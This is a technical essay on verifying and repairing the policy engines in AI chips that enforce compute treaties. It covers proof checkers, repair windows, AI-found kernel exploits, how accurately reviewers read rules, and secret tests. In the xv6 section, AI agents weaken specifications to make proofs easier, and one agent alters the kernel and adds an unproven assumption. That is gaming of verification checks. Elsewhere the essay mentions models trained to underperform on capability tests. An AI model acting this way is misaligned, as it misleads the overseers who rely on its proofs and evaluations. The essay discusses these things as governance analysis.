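Finding a proof can take hours of computing, while checking one is usually quick. In 1996 George Necula and Peter Lee used this difference in proof-carrying code. The author of a program supplies a proof that the program is safe, and the device only has to run a small proof checker to verify it. The device's owner does not need to trust the author, because an invalid proof fails the check.

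Linux researchers have revived the idea for safe programs that the eBPF checker rejects. Cai and colleagues describe a program that stores two lists in an 800-byte buffer. The first list can fill 0 to 800 bytes, and the second may use only the space that remains. The eBPF checker works out that the second list starts at most 800 bytes into the buffer and is at most 800 bytes long, but it doesn't track how the two numbers are related. It therefore calculates that the second list could reach byte 1,600 and rejects the program. With an extension called BCF, the kernel generates the condition under which the program would go out of bounds, and a solver outside the kernel produces a proof that the condition can never hold. The proof has 33 steps and takes up 852 bytes, and it relies mainly on the fact that the start plus the remaining space is always 800.

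The proof checker then becomes part of the trusted computing base. The 13 bugs mentioned earlier, which Cai's group found, were all in BCF's proof checker, which runs only on kernels with BCF's patches. For one kind of step, the checker accepted the proof's stated conclusion without checking anything. Such steps made up 7.2% of all proof steps in a set of 361 real program files, so legitimate proofs had been relying on them.

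Another bug was a rule of algebra that holds for ordinary integers but fails for the fixed-size integers computers use. To compare y × a with x × a, the rule compared y with x and looked at the sign of a. With signed 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, 64 × 2 wraps around to −128. The computer finds that 64 × 2 is less than 0 × 2, while the rule gives the opposite result. Any claim can be proved from this contradiction, and Cai's group built a proof that BCF's checker accepted for every possible claim. They found the error when they tried to prove the rule and failed.

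Their replacement, Keel, is about 6,600 lines of C and is 1.3 times as fast as the old checker overall. The proofs that link the C code to a Lean model and bound its running time come to about 65,000 lines. The guarantee still depends on the C compiler and on the eBPF checker, which produces the condition to be proven. If that condition is wrong, Keel could still accept a valid proof of it.

A 6,600-line proof checker would be larger than the 5,000 lines assumed earlier for a whole rule engine. The run-time tests suggested earlier are a far simpler way to ensure memory safety. An on-chip proof checker makes more sense for promises that should bind the authorities who sign the policies. For example, the authorities might promise owners that a cluster of at most 1,024 chips with a valid license will always be allowed to run. The chip could then refuse any new policy that came without a proof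 that it keeps this promise, even if all seven authorities had signed it.

The chip might not need a supplied proof for a loop-free rule. A rule with ten different comparisons has at most 1,024 combinations of true and false, and a small processor could try them all in well under a second. Some combinations cannot occur, such as a license being both less than 30 and more than 90 days old. The chip might therefore reject a harmless policy that breaks the promise only in an impossible case, but it would never accept one that breaks it in a possible case.

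### When the specification is wrong

The job-counting mistake from the smart-contract comparison shows how a proof can succeed without showing that a policy enforces the intended limit. That policy recorded a job's operations only when the job ended, so an owner could start 50 jobs at once. If the signatories had written the requirement as "no job may start if the recorded total plus the job's maximum exceeds 10^25", the faulty policy would meet it, and a proof assistant would confirm this. If they had written "the operations performed by all jobs together never exceed 10^25", the proof would have failed on the case of two jobs running at the same time.

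Experts make such mistakes too. Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026), in *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, used AI agents to verify xv6, a small operating-system kernel written for teaching. One of their theorems was meant to show that files survive a power failure, but it assumed a fresh copy of the original disk after every restart, so it proved nothing about files that a crash might damage. An agent had noted the problem in a long design document, but neither researcher had read that far. They learned of it late in the project, when they asked the agent to file away the documents of completed projects and it replied that this project was unfinished.

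They reduced the danger by making the final theorem about something a person can observe, which is what appears on the screen when a user types certain commands, including after a restart. The thousands of intermediate statements need less review, because if one is wrong in a way that matters, the final proof fails. A policy engine could have a similar theorem about its visible results, for example that the accelerator never receives data for a forbidden workload. The theorem would still have to define a forbidden workload, and the treaty's lawyers should be able to read that definition.

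### AI-written proofs

Davidad argues that HACMS, a 2010s project of the US military's research agency DARPA, showed that engineers can make software "completely free of exploitable bugs". He expects AI to make this much cheaper, but still expects a lot of work, such as adding Nvidia's drivers to seL4 and verifying them. He is less sure about securing hardware against physical attacks.

In the best-known HACMS test, attackers who started with control of one part of a drone's computer could not break out into the rest. This is good evidence that seL4 kept the parts separate, but a failed attack cannot show that no exploitable bug exists, and the engineers had formally verified only selected parts of the software.

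The evidence that AI reduces the work of writing proofs has become much stronger in 2026. In February, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues reported in *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (2026) that a small language model could prove 51.67% of 660 important theorems from the seL4 project. The best earlier result was 27.06%, from GPT-4 on a different selection of 340 theorems. These tests are easier than a new project, because people had already found true statements to prove and collected the supporting facts. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) then found that an ordinary coding agent, given a whole lemma to prove on its own, did better than systems designed for writing proofs.

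Larger projects followed, including CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves like the C program. Its first verified version took about three person-years and 42,000 lines of Coq. According to the title of *CompCert4Lean* (2026), parallel coding agents translated the compiler to Lean in six weeks. The part they set out to convert had grown to about 149,000 lines. The paper warns that Lean can accept a valid proof of a statement that the agents mistranslated, so the new theorems need to be compared with the originals.

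The xv6 project started without an existing proof and covered 6,657 lines of kernel code in 102 days, including the time to build the framework. If both researchers worked on it throughout, that is about seven person-months, compared with 20 person-years for seL4's proof. The agents wrote 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for every line of the kernel, while seL4 needed about 23. Rocq checks the proofs, so nobody has to read them.

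The comparison with seL4 makes AI look somewhat better than it should. The xv6 theorem does not show that the kernel will ever respond to a command, or that one process can't obtain another's secrets, while seL4 has proofs of both kinds for some configurations. The two researchers are also leading experts on operating systems, and their instructions to the agents were about three times as long as their paper. The xv6 proof goes further in other respects. It covers the boot code, and it is about the compiled bytes, so a compiler error can't invalidate it. The work exposed ten bugs in the kernel, one in a program that runs on it, and one in the official model of the RISC-V processor.

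Kaashoek and Zeldovich found the agents good at filling in proofs but poor at choosing what to prove. For the file system, the agents reasoned about individual disk blocks and could not finish until the researchers made them describe files and directories instead. Three parts of the project needed three attempts each. In early versions, specifications and proofs were in the same file, and agents sometimes weakened a specification to make its proof easier. One agent, unable to prove a function that contained a bug, altered the kernel and added an unproven assumption. The researchers then kept specifications in separate files and added an automatic check that lists every assumption behind the final theorem.

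A policy engine is smaller than xv6 and could be much simpler, so fully proving its code correct now looks practical. AI has reduced the work of writing proofs more than the work of deciding what to prove. An authority that used AI agents to verify an engine would still need people who could write the specification and notice if an agent changed it.

### What the proofs would not cover

A proof about software holds only if the processor behaves as the model predicts, and an AI chip's owner may be able to make it misbehave. If a voltage fault makes the processor skip the comparison that checks a license's age, the proof that the comparison is correct no longer helps. Engineers can include some faults in the model. For example, they might assume that any single instruction may fail, then prove that checking the license twice still rejects an expired one. That proof would not cover an owner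 who disturbs both checks.

The model may also be wrong about a processor that nobody has tampered with. In the RISC-V error that the xv6 project exposed, the model allowed one processor core to accidentally restore an entry that another core had just removed from the tables that control access to memory. To look for similar errors, Kaashoek and Zeldovich ran small test programs on an emulator, a real circuit board and a simulated processor design. Their model allowed every result they observed, though such tests cannot rule out a mismatch.

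Side channels are another gap. A program can compute the right answer and still reveal a secret through its running time or power use. seL4's proof of confidentiality covers the places where the kernel stores data, but it doesn't cover timing. So even if every line of the policy engine matched its specification, an owner might still extract a chip's attestation key, with the consequences described for the Kigen eSIM.

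Proofs also reduce the risk only from the code they cover. At the earlier rate of 0.05 exploitable defects per thousand lines, a 5,000-line rule engine and 10,000 lines of other firmware have a 53% chance of containing at least one. Proving 4,000 lines of the engine would lower this only to 42%. If a verified kernel like seL4 also isolated the engine from the other firmware, the unproven code that must be trusted would shrink to about 2,800 lines (the kernel's boot code and assembly and the rest of the engine), and the chance would fall to about 13%. This assumes that the engine does not rely on the other firmware to measure the cluster or stop the accelerator.

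## Repairing the policy engine after deployment

An authority would choose a rich policy language partly to avoid changing the firmware. But a richer language needs a larger engine, which has more defects, and only a firmware update can repair them. Proofs can reduce defects but won't eliminate them.

Whoever can repair the engine can also replace every rule in it, because a firmware update can change any of the engine's code. Separate keys for policies and firmware would not solve this, because holders of the firmware key could still install an engine that ignores the policies.

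### Approving a repair

Petrie and Aarne briefly outline how a chip could check that k of n authorities have approved an update. The chip computes the new firmware's fingerprint and goes through the attached signatures. It skips signatures from unknown signers and counts each signer only once, so that one authority cannot supply all k signatures. It accepts the firmware once it has counted k valid signatures. The procedure does not depend on what the update does, so a repair needs the same approval as a new rule.

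Under a five-of-seven rule, three authorities can block a repair. In the basic arrangement that Aarne and Petrie describe, all approvers must sign, so any one of them can block it. A veto protects states from abusive rules, but it can also prevent a flaw from being fixed. Aarne and Petrie warn that a state that had found a way around the rules on its own chips could refuse to sign any update. Everyone else's firmware would then expire, and their chips would lock.

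To prevent this, they would let a smaller group, such as a majority, extend the life of the current firmware. When the update is a repair, though, an extension keeps the flawed version in use. A few approvers could sign the repair in public and secretly sign an extension of the old version for their own data centers. Remote attestation would expose chips running the old version, unless their owner claimed they had been lost in transit. Aarne and Petrie also suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a guarantee processor that numbers everything it signs and refuses to sign conflicting versions, but they leave the details to further research.

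The lighter approval that Petrie and Aarne suggest for parameter changes within a set range could speed up some repairs. Designers could give each helper function an on/off switch and set an adjustable maximum for each input. If someone found a flaw in the helper that merges operation logs, three of the seven authorities could turn it off that day while all seven examined a full repair. Policies that needed the helper would then fall back to a stricter rule. The three authorities could misuse the switches to idle chips, but they could not give the engine new powers. The switches would not help with a flaw in the parser or the signature check, which the chip always needs.

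An approved repair also has to reach the chips. Owners who profit from a flaw won't install the repair voluntarily, so the authorities would rely on licenses that require a minimum firmware version. If the flaw is in the license check itself, an owner may be able to ignore the update deadline and the other rules, which is a good reason to keep that check small and separate from the rest of the engine.

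### A window of 165 days

Suppose a researcher reports a flaw to the authorities. Engineers need 30 days to write and test a repair, and the signatories need another 45 to approve it. Until then, the authorities keep issuing 90-day licenses that accept the old firmware. An owner who renews on the last day before approval can use the flaw for 30 + 45 + 90 = 165 days after the report. The total is longer if the owner found the flaw before the researcher did.

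In 165 days, 100,000 H100s at top speed could perform about 2.9 × 10^27 operations, or 29 times the threshold in California's law. Real training runs would perform fewer. The authorities could shorten each part of the window, at a cost:

| Part | Assumed | Shorter | Cost of the shorter time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing and testing the repair | 30 days | 10 days | Greater risk that the repair fails or blocks honest work |
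| Approval | 45 days | 10 days | Less review of a file that could change every rule |
| Expiry of the last old license | 90 days | 30 days | Three times as many renewals, and less time to recover if the licensing service fails |
| Total | 165 days | 50 days | |

In the Supermicro case, two repairs failed before a third worked, which shows the risk of hurrying the first step. If the engine has a proof, engineers must also update the proof before the signatories can rely on it again.

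The authorities could save more time by shortening licenses only when they learn of a flaw. If they issued only 10-day licenses from the day of the report, the last 90-day license would expire on day 90. The repair would be ready on day 75, and the last 10-day license for the old firmware would expire by day 85. The window would shrink from 165 days to 90 without reducing testing or review. Owners would have to renew nine times as often during the emergency, and they would learn from the change that the engine has a flaw. The method also fails if owners can stockpile licenses.

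Publishing the repair gives away more, because anyone can compare the old and new firmware to see what changed. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's model wrote working attacks on the Linux kernel, starting from only a flaw's public identifier and a pointer to the code change that repaired it. One attack, which combined several flaws, took less than a day and cost under $2,000. In the 165-day example, owners would have 90 days to use a flaw that the repair had revealed, or 15 days with emergency licenses.

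Authorities could encrypt the update, but flexHEG's designers want outsiders to be able to audit the code. Encryption also would not hide the flaw from the signatories, who would study the repair for up to 45 days before anyone installed it. Some signatories may be governments whose own companies hold the chips.

### Flaws that no update can reach

A chip whose firmware expired would fall back on the baseline ruleset, which no authority could revoke. Nobody could repair a flaw in this ruleset without the users' cooperation, which Petrie and Aarne call a major downside. The chip could not distinguish a repair from a new restriction, since each would be a signed file that makes the baseline permit less.

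Suppose the baseline allows clusters of up to 16 chips but stores the count in a single byte, which wraps back to 0 after 255. A cluster of 272 chips would be counted as 16, and so would a cluster of 65,552. An owner could let its license expire and run a huge cluster under the baseline indefinitely. The authorities could publish a corrected version, but the owner would have no reason to install it.

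Any irrevocable promise to owners has this weakness. Aarne and Petrie discuss a "ratchet", under which rules can only become more permissive. The simplest way to create one is never to force updates, but they acknowledge that authorities then could not make owners patch security flaws. A promise that expired after, say, five years would protect owners for less time but also limit how long a mistake lasted. Designers should also keep any permanent rule to a few comparisons and have several teams prove it correct before manufacture.

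Boot code in read-only memory is equally permanent, as the Tegra and checkm8 flaws showed. Petrie and Aarne cite an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that an old generation of AI chips remains useful for frontier development for 2.7 to 3.9 years after its successor launches. Owners can use the old chips even longer for smaller jobs. A flaw in this boot code could therefore matter for years, compared with 165 days for one in updatable firmware.

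### How long repairs take in practice

The best measurements of patching speed come from phone chips. As with an AI chip, one company often writes the firmware while another sells or operates the device. *Vulnerability, Where Art Thou?* (Klischies, Mackensen and Moonsamy, 2024) catalogs 3,676 flaws in the firmware and drivers of 437 phone chipsets. Samsung had a patch ready within 90 days for 46.9% of the flaws that outsiders reported, and Qualcomm for 19.9%. Samsung needed 185 days to patch 95% of them, and Qualcomm needed 348. Neither company seemed to patch severe flaws faster than minor ones.

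The phone makers then had to turn each patch into an update. For the flaws they fixed, half of the affected phone models had an update within 71 days of the flaw's publication, but the slowest 5% took more than 266 days. For a typical flaw, the last model received its update 182 days after the first. An attacker could therefore study the fix on an updated phone and use it to attack one that had not yet been updated. About 40% of the flaws whose fixes should have reached phones did not appear in any public list of fixes, although some makers may have fixed them without saying so.

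These figures make the assumed 30 days for a repair look optimistic. The delays may be shorter for AI chips, because engineers would test a repair on a few chip models instead of hundreds of phones, and no radio regulator would have to approve it. Klischies and colleagues cite earlier research in which 96% of Chrome's flaws had a fix on the day the flaws were published. Google writes and distributes Chrome, so no second company has to repackage the fix. An accelerator maker that ran the policy engine on its own processor could release fixes in much the same way, but a separate guarantee processor from another company would add that step.

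Old flaws can last much longer when nobody enforces a deadline. *AutoFirm* (2024), a study of firmware in internet-connected devices, reports that about 80% of the known flaws in reused libraries were at least four years old when the manufacturer released the firmware containing them. The study dates flaws by library version, so it may count some that manufacturers had repaired without changing the version number.

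Some of the delay comes from manual work. *An Empirical Study of the TianoCore Community* (Siavash, Boult and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 13 people who work with EDK II, the open-source firmware affected by PixieFail. Respondents mostly moved patches between their organizations' versions of the code by hand, and none reported a formal program that pays outsiders for finding flaws. Thirteen volunteers can't represent the industry, but the PixieFail repairs went through a similar chain of companies. If several chip makers adapted one policy engine, each would have to fit every repair to its own version.

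### AI systems that find flaws

There is now a much larger test of the estimate of 0.05 exploitable defects per thousand lines. In October 2026 OpenAI ran an unreleased model against the latest Linux kernel, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026). One group of AI agents selected the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel. Others found 2,308 possible bugs there within 12 hours and reproduced 1,724 of them. The agents then turned 948 distinct flaws into attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The run cost about $1.2 million.

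The agents examined 7% of 40 million lines, or about 2.8 million, and found roughly 0.34 exploitable flaws per thousand lines. At that rate, the chance of at least one exploitable flaw would be 29% in an engine of 1,000 lines, 82% in one of 5,000 and 99.9% in one of 20,000. A new engine in a memory-safe language should have fewer flaws per line than the kernel, which is mostly C code from thousands of contributors, but the agents probably missed some flaws. The figures come from OpenAI, whose researchers found in an earlier run that 20 of 200 claimed successes had used a different flaw from the one assigned.

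Code written in a memory-safe language can still contain memory errors. Anthropic's model found one in a virtual machine monitor that was written in such a language and that keeps cloud customers' virtual machines apart. The error was in one of the few places where the language lets programmers handle memory directly, as code that controls hardware must. A policy engine would need some code of that kind to stop the accelerator.

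Old code can still contain undiscovered flaws. Anthropic's model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, during a thousand runs that cost less than $20,000 in total. Aarne and Petrie suggest that early firmware should expire after a month, so that engineers can repair it quickly, and that later versions could last longer as the firmware stabilizes. But if no one reports a flaw for a few years, the reason may be only that no one has yet searched with a strong enough model.

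Less advanced models have this skill too. flyingpenguin's *FreeBSD CVE-2026-4747 Log Suggests Mythos is a Marketing Trick*, a critic's blog post, says that FreeBSD, another operating system, repaired one of the flaws on 26 March 2026, and that a security company using an older Anthropic model had an attack ready by 29 March. In a separate test, all eight open-weight models could also detect the flaw. Detecting a flaw that others have already found is easier than searching a whole system, so this doesn't show that the models are equally good. But it suggests that many chip owners could find flaws, or at least use published repairs to build attacks.

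This weakens the assumption that a flaw stays secret while seven authorities discuss the repair. Linux's private security list received two or three reports a week in 2024 and five to ten a day by March 2026, many of them duplicates from researchers using similar tools. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, wrote that "AI detected bugs are pretty much by definition not secret" (Tom's Hardware, *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*). Several owners may already know about a flaw when a researcher reports it to the authorities.

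Repair has not yet kept up with discovery. When Carlini and colleagues published their results in April, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws. Ten days after OpenAI's run began, 61 of the 948 flaws had a repair in the main Linux code, and 299 were under public discussion. But in November, Torvalds wrote that fixes were arriving faster than new reports, which "sounds lovely if true", according to ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel vulnerabilities* (2026).

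### Smaller engines or faster repairs

Linux's developers have responded in both ways. Slashdot's *AI Finds So Many Linux Bugs* (2026) reports that Canonical, which publishes Ubuntu, moved to a two-week update cycle. Other developers have deleted code. Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel nears record 2,000 vulnerabilities per release* (2026) reports that in April one developer proposed removing nearly 28,000 lines of networking code for obsolete hardware, because maintainers had to investigate every flaw that AI tools found in it, even if nobody used the hardware.

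A policy engine's designers can search it before release, as signatories could search a policy. OpenAI's run cost about 43 cents per line examined, so searching 20,000 lines would cost under $10,000 at the same price. Even the largest engine would be cheap to search repeatedly. Suppose such searches removed 90% of the flaws and left 0.034 per thousand lines. If owners eventually found every remaining flaw, and each stayed usable for one repair window, the average total exposure would be:

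| Engine | Flaws left on average | Exposure with 165-day repairs | Exposure with 50-day repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 lines | 0.034 | 6 days | 2 days |
| 5,000 lines | 0.17 | 28 days | 9 days |
| 20,000 lines | 0.68 | 112 days | 34 days |

Under these assumptions, replacing a bytecode engine with a rule language cuts the exposure to a quarter, faster repair cuts it to a little under a third, and doing both cuts it to a thirteenth. A smaller engine also speeds up repair, because signatories have less code to check when judging whether a change is safe.

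The case for a small engine is stronger for the largest clusters. At top speed, 100,000 H100s would perform 10^26 operations in under six days, so even a 50-day window would be far too long to protect a compute cap. A cluster of 1,000 chips would need about 19 months, and the authorities could repair most flaws well before then. They could therefore give large clusters much shorter licenses than small ones and deliver them over a one-way link. But even a very short license can't prevent harm from a flaw that the authorities haven't found, so the main thing the engine's designers can control is the number of flaws in it.

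## Whether treaty partners and chip owners can read a policy

Searching an engine for flaws mainly reassures the party that runs the search. The other signatories must still decide whether to approve a policy, and owners must decide whether to buy chips that will enforce it. Both groups need to know what the policy's text means, whether the chip runs that text, and whether the engine enforces anything else. Evidence on one point does not settle the others, since an owner could fully understand a two-line rule and still have a chip that runs a different one.

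### What the text means

The earlier example rule limits licenses to 90 days and clusters to 1,024 chips, unless the owner has registered the training run. Anyone can read the two limits in a parameter file, but they have to look in the firmware to learn whether two groups of chips joined by a slow link count as one cluster, and whether the 90 days start when the authority signs the license or when the chip accepts it.

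A loop-free rule also shows how the conditions combine. It allows three of the eight possible combinations, and the signatories could print all eight beside the rule for a lawyer to check against the treaty. The firmware would still need to define the names `cluster.chips` and `run.registered`.

Only a specialist can read a limit written in bytecode. In eBPF's format, the instruction "skip the next three instructions if register 2 exceeds 1,024" is the eight bytes `25 02 03 00 00 04 00 00`. If the first byte were 35, the program would also skip them at exactly 1,024, and would treat a cluster of 1,024 chips as over the limit. Software can turn the bytes back into readable instructions, but a reader still has to follow every jump.

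An authority might use a trained classifier for the automated scanning described earlier, for example to judge whether several small clusters are secretly working on one job, though it would be useless for checking a date. The policy would then contain thousands or millions of learned numbers, so signatories could find out what it does only by testing it. If it made no mistakes in 30,000 tests on honest workloads, they could be 95% confident that it wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000. Even at that rate, hourly checks on 1,000 clusters could produce two or three false alarms a day. Signatories would also learn little from these tests about how the classifier handles workloads that an owner had designed to fool it.

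### How accurately people read rules

Short rules are easier to misread than they look. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked 41 people, including graduate students and software engineers, to read AWS policies about access to stored files. One policy combined several narrow statements with a broad one that opened every storage area, and only 61% listed everything the policy allowed. The participants also compared two policies that were worded differently but permitted exactly the same requests. Only 44% recognized that the second policy added no permissions, and 39% that it removed none.

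The participants then repeated the tasks with a tool that describes what a policy permits, and their scores rose to 100%, 95% and 93%. They always read the raw text first, so practice explains part of the improvement, but the researchers estimate that it probably doesn't explain most of it. The tool calculates an exact description of the permitted requests, asks a language model to shorten it, and measures how closely the short version matches the exact one. For 27 of 546 AWS policies, the short version had almost nothing in common with the exact one, so signatories who used such a tool should accept only short versions that match exactly. Without the tool, language models from 2025 predicted the right answer for 59–68% of requests, compared with 50% for guessing. Newer models may do better.

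People also seem inclined to approve rules. *STL* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) asked 62 people whether each of a set of formal rules for a team of robots playing capture the flag guaranteed a win, allowed a loss, or was impossible to follow. They were right 45% of the time. When a rule allowed the team to lose, they were wrong more often than right, and they were almost as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Rewriting the formulas as indented English or as decision trees made no significant difference. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it tended to be especially overconfident.

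The robot rules included conditions about time, such as what must hold between two moments, which the 1,024-chip rule doesn't need. But a signatory also has to judge whether a rule always prevents an outcome, and approving a rule that doesn't is worse than rejecting one that does. Translating a treaty into a rule may be harder still. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) tested whether people could translate temporal logic, a formal language for rules about sequences of events, into English and back. According to Siu and colleagues, the participants were mostly good at turning formulas into English but made many mistakes turning English into formulas, even though they were students or researchers who had worked with the logic.

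Having several reviewers makes an overly broad policy less likely to be approved. If a hostile signatory needed four others to approve such a policy, and each of their reviewers had the 39% chance of missing the problem, all four would miss it about 2% of the time. This assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are unrelated, and a shared tendency to approve would make the figure higher.

### Code that looks innocent

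The participants in these studies did not face an author who had disguised a trap as an honest mistake. The Underhanded C Contest asks programmers to write such traps in short, readable code. In its 2015 task, on nuclear disarmament, two invented countries use a detector that compares a warhead's radiation with a reference pattern and outputs only yes or no. Contestants had to write a comparison that normally worked but would accept a fake under conditions the host country could arrange.

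Craver (2016), the contest's organizer, reports more than 40 entries in *Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest*. Linus Åkesson won with about 60 lines. One of his files defined a number type as 8 bytes long, while another used a standard type of the same name that was 4 bytes long. The comparison therefore ignored half of the radiation pattern and shrank the differences in the rest, so a warhead with most of its plutonium missing could pass. Each file looked correct when read alone. Åkesson notes in *Faking Fissile Material* that the hidden behavior also had to look like an ordinary bug, so that a signatory caught using it could deny bad intent.

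Other entries misbehaved only when someone changed something on the computer they ran on, such as its clock. Inspection experts told the organizers that they could not rule out such tampering, because the host country might have custody of the machines. An AI chip's owner would have the same opportunity to tamper.

The contest doesn't show how often reviewers would miss a trap, since the judges knew that every entry contained one. Many of the tricks depended on peculiarities of C, and a policy language with a single kind of number would have prevented Åkesson's. But Åkesson's trick worked because two pieces of code used one name for different things, and that could happen in even the simplest format. If an engine's `max_cluster_chips` actually counted boards of eight chips, a limit of 1,024 would permit 8,192 chips, and nobody who read only the parameter file would notice.

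### Whether the chip runs that text

After the signatories agree on a text, they need evidence that the chips run it, and the evidence has to convince a party that distrusts the manufacturer. For the engine's firmware, this starts with reproducible builds. Compiling the same source code twice often produces two different files, because the build process may record details such as the time and folder names. A reproducible build removes these differences, so anyone with the same source, compiler and settings gets an identical file. A signatory can then compile the firmware itself and compare the result with the file the manufacturer wants signed. A match shows that nobody added code between the source and the firmware. Bytecode policies need the same check, but a loop-free rule doesn't if the chip reads the same text as the signatories.

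Everyone could still be using the same corrupted compiler. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson described a compiler that inserts a backdoor into other programs and passes this behavior on to new versions of itself, leaving no trace in the source code. Signatories can guard against this by rebuilding the compiler with unrelated compilers and comparing the results. Classifiers are harder to reproduce, because two training runs on parallel hardware often produce slightly different weights. A signatory could confirm that everyone had received the same classifier, but probably not that it came from the declared training data.

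Attestation extends the comparison to a working chip. The chip can sign the fingerprints of its engine and policy together with a random number from the party requesting the attestation, so that nobody can replay an old answer. But the signature proves only that someone with the chip's key made the statement. If the manufacturer installed the key, it could have kept a copy, and it could also certify a key for a chip with a different design.

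The random scans suggested earlier, which compare chips with the published design, would need large samples. If the manufacturer had altered 1% of the chips, a sample of 300 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. If it had altered 1 in 1,000, the same chance would require a sample of about 3,000. Opening a chip to scan it usually destroys it. A hundred altered chips in a cluster of 100,000 would add little forbidden computing, but a single chip that leaked its attestation key could support many false reports. Scans can also miss small changes. In 2013, Georg Becker and colleagues showed that altering the chemical treatment of a few transistors could sabotage a circuit without changing its visible layout.

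These methods are more developed for hardware than for software. In *“Underhanded C” Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, the nonprofit that sponsored the 2015 contest, recommends random selection, reverse engineering and "blind buys". It adds that arms control has no standards for writing or reviewing code and no consensus on how to develop trusted software.

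### Instruments that both sides could inspect

A chip that runs the approved policy might also obey other instructions, such as an undocumented command to stop. Neither the policy's text nor its fingerprint would reveal the command. Outsiders would have to examine the engine's source code and circuits, and ideally they would also have a proof that the accelerator stops only for openly stated reasons.

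Nuclear arms control has the same problem with information barriers. An information barrier is an instrument that measures a warhead, compares the result with agreed criteria, and shows only pass or fail, because the full measurement would reveal secrets of the weapon's design. The UK Ministry of Defence's *UK Arms Control Verification Programme*, a 2010 summary, states that both parties need full trust in the device. The host fears it might leak secrets, and the inspectors fear it might pass a fake warhead.

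Designers have responded by keeping the instruments simple. The UK and Norway agreed in 2007 to develop a barrier that would be "robust, simple and relatively inexpensive", according to *Research into Nuclear Disarmament* (2012) by NORSAR, one of the Norwegian laboratories involved. *Disarmament Hacking 2.0* (2021) describes a prototype with as few components as possible, though it is built on a versatile single-board computer and its designers did not intend it for real warheads. In 2019 Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser used a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that nobody at the time would have hidden a trap in it for warhead inspectors.

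The UK and Norway tested their barrier in June 2009. They swapped roles to avoid spreading weapons secrets. Norway played a nuclear state dismantling a bomb, and the UK sent the inspectors. Radioactive cobalt stood in for plutonium. The teams used the barrier four times, and each time it confirmed the material. The inspectors reported high confidence that the declared object had moved through the whole process.

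That confidence depended on steps the exercise had skipped. The host supplied the equipment, and the teams only pretended to authenticate it. Some of the seals meant to reveal tampering also peeled off the painted walls. The barrier could show that the container held the expected material, but no measurement could prove that the object was the declared type of bomb. A compute cap has a similar gap, because a chip can correctly count its own operations but can't show that the owner has no other chips.

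In the 2010 exercise, the UK played the host, with orders to put security first, and the Norwegian inspectors left with little confidence in what they had learned. They chose seals at random and kept some to take apart, much as a treaty body might sample chips, but both sides lost sight of the other seals before the host applied them. The two teams had also agreed on how long each visit to "the facility" could last. The inspectors thought this meant the room with the container, but the host meant the whole building, including the changing area, so changing clothes used up much of each visit. Parties to a chip treaty could similarly disagree about what "cluster" covers.

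A guarantee processor would be harder to inspect than a device that recognizes one material, because it also has to encrypt data, install updates and check signatures. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival states could review an existing design or create a new one together, with each side justifying every choice. They argue that this makes a hidden weakness harder to insert, and cite suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards.

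If the states can't cooperate that closely, two blocs could each build a processor to the same specification, and the device would lock whenever the outputs differed. A backdoor in one processor then couldn't approve forbidden work by itself. But a bloc could secretly design its processor to disagree on command, which would let it stop the other bloc's chips. The majority rule for three processors described earlier would prevent this, as long as no bloc supplied two of them. Aarne and Petrie also consider letting each bloc build the protective enclosures for the other's chips, because the builder would want them to be hard to defeat. They reject this for guarantee processors, since the builder could use deliberate flaws in the license mechanism to restrict the other bloc.

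### Rules that lose their value when published

All of these checks work best when everyone can read everything, but some rules would stop working if owners could read them. An owner with a copy of a workload classifier could test disguised workloads on private computers until one passed. Keeping the classifier secret would only slow this down, because the owner also holds the chips that run it. If 10,000 chips each checked their workload every ten minutes, the owner could observe 1.44 million verdicts a day.

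Publishing tests for dangerous capabilities would cause worse problems. A developer who knew the questions could train a model to fail them on purpose, and questions about biological weapons might be dangerous to publish at all. Even without the questions, developers might train models to underperform, and Petrie and colleagues call robustness against this a very difficult open problem.

Secret tests are also hard to reconcile with Davidad's requirement that chips restrict owners only through openly disclosed policies. He exempts confidential evaluation data, but this exemption is hard to limit. Suppose a public rule stops any training run whose model scores above 20% on a secret test of hacking skill. An authority could stop all large training runs by filling the test with questions that every model can answer, and owners could not tell whether their runs had been stopped because the test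 was rigged or because their models were dangerous.

Several compromises would limit the damage:

| Compromise | What the owner gains | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the test's fingerprint now and its questions after a year | Proof that nobody swapped the test | The owner discovers a rigged test a year late |
| Let experts from every signatory read the test | Review by parties with different interests | More people can leak it |
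| Run the test first on models that everyone considers harmless | Evidence that the test doesn't stop everything | A rigged test could single out one owner's model |
| Let a failed test start a review instead of stopping the chip | A hearing before any loss | A forbidden run continues during the review |

Leaks and the review period are both serious weak points. If each of seven signatories had a 5% chance of leaking the test in a given year, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 30%. During a 14-day review, 100,000 H100s at top speed could perform about 2.4 × 10^26 operations, more than twice the threshold in California's law.

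Petrie and colleagues propose evaluations in which the guarantee processor would run the test on the model and release only the result, so the authority wouldn't see the model and the developer wouldn't see the questions. This information barrier doesn't show the owner that the test is fair. A signatory that could choose the questions freely might also use them to learn about the model, perhaps one fact per test.

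Public limits on what a secret test may do seem more promising than any way of reviewing its contents. The published rule could apply the test only to clusters of more than 1,024 chips, and only after the license check. An owner with 500 chips could then confirm from the public text alone that the secret test would not stop them. Owners of the largest clusters, whom the rule is mainly meant to restrain, would still have to trust the signatories about the secret part.
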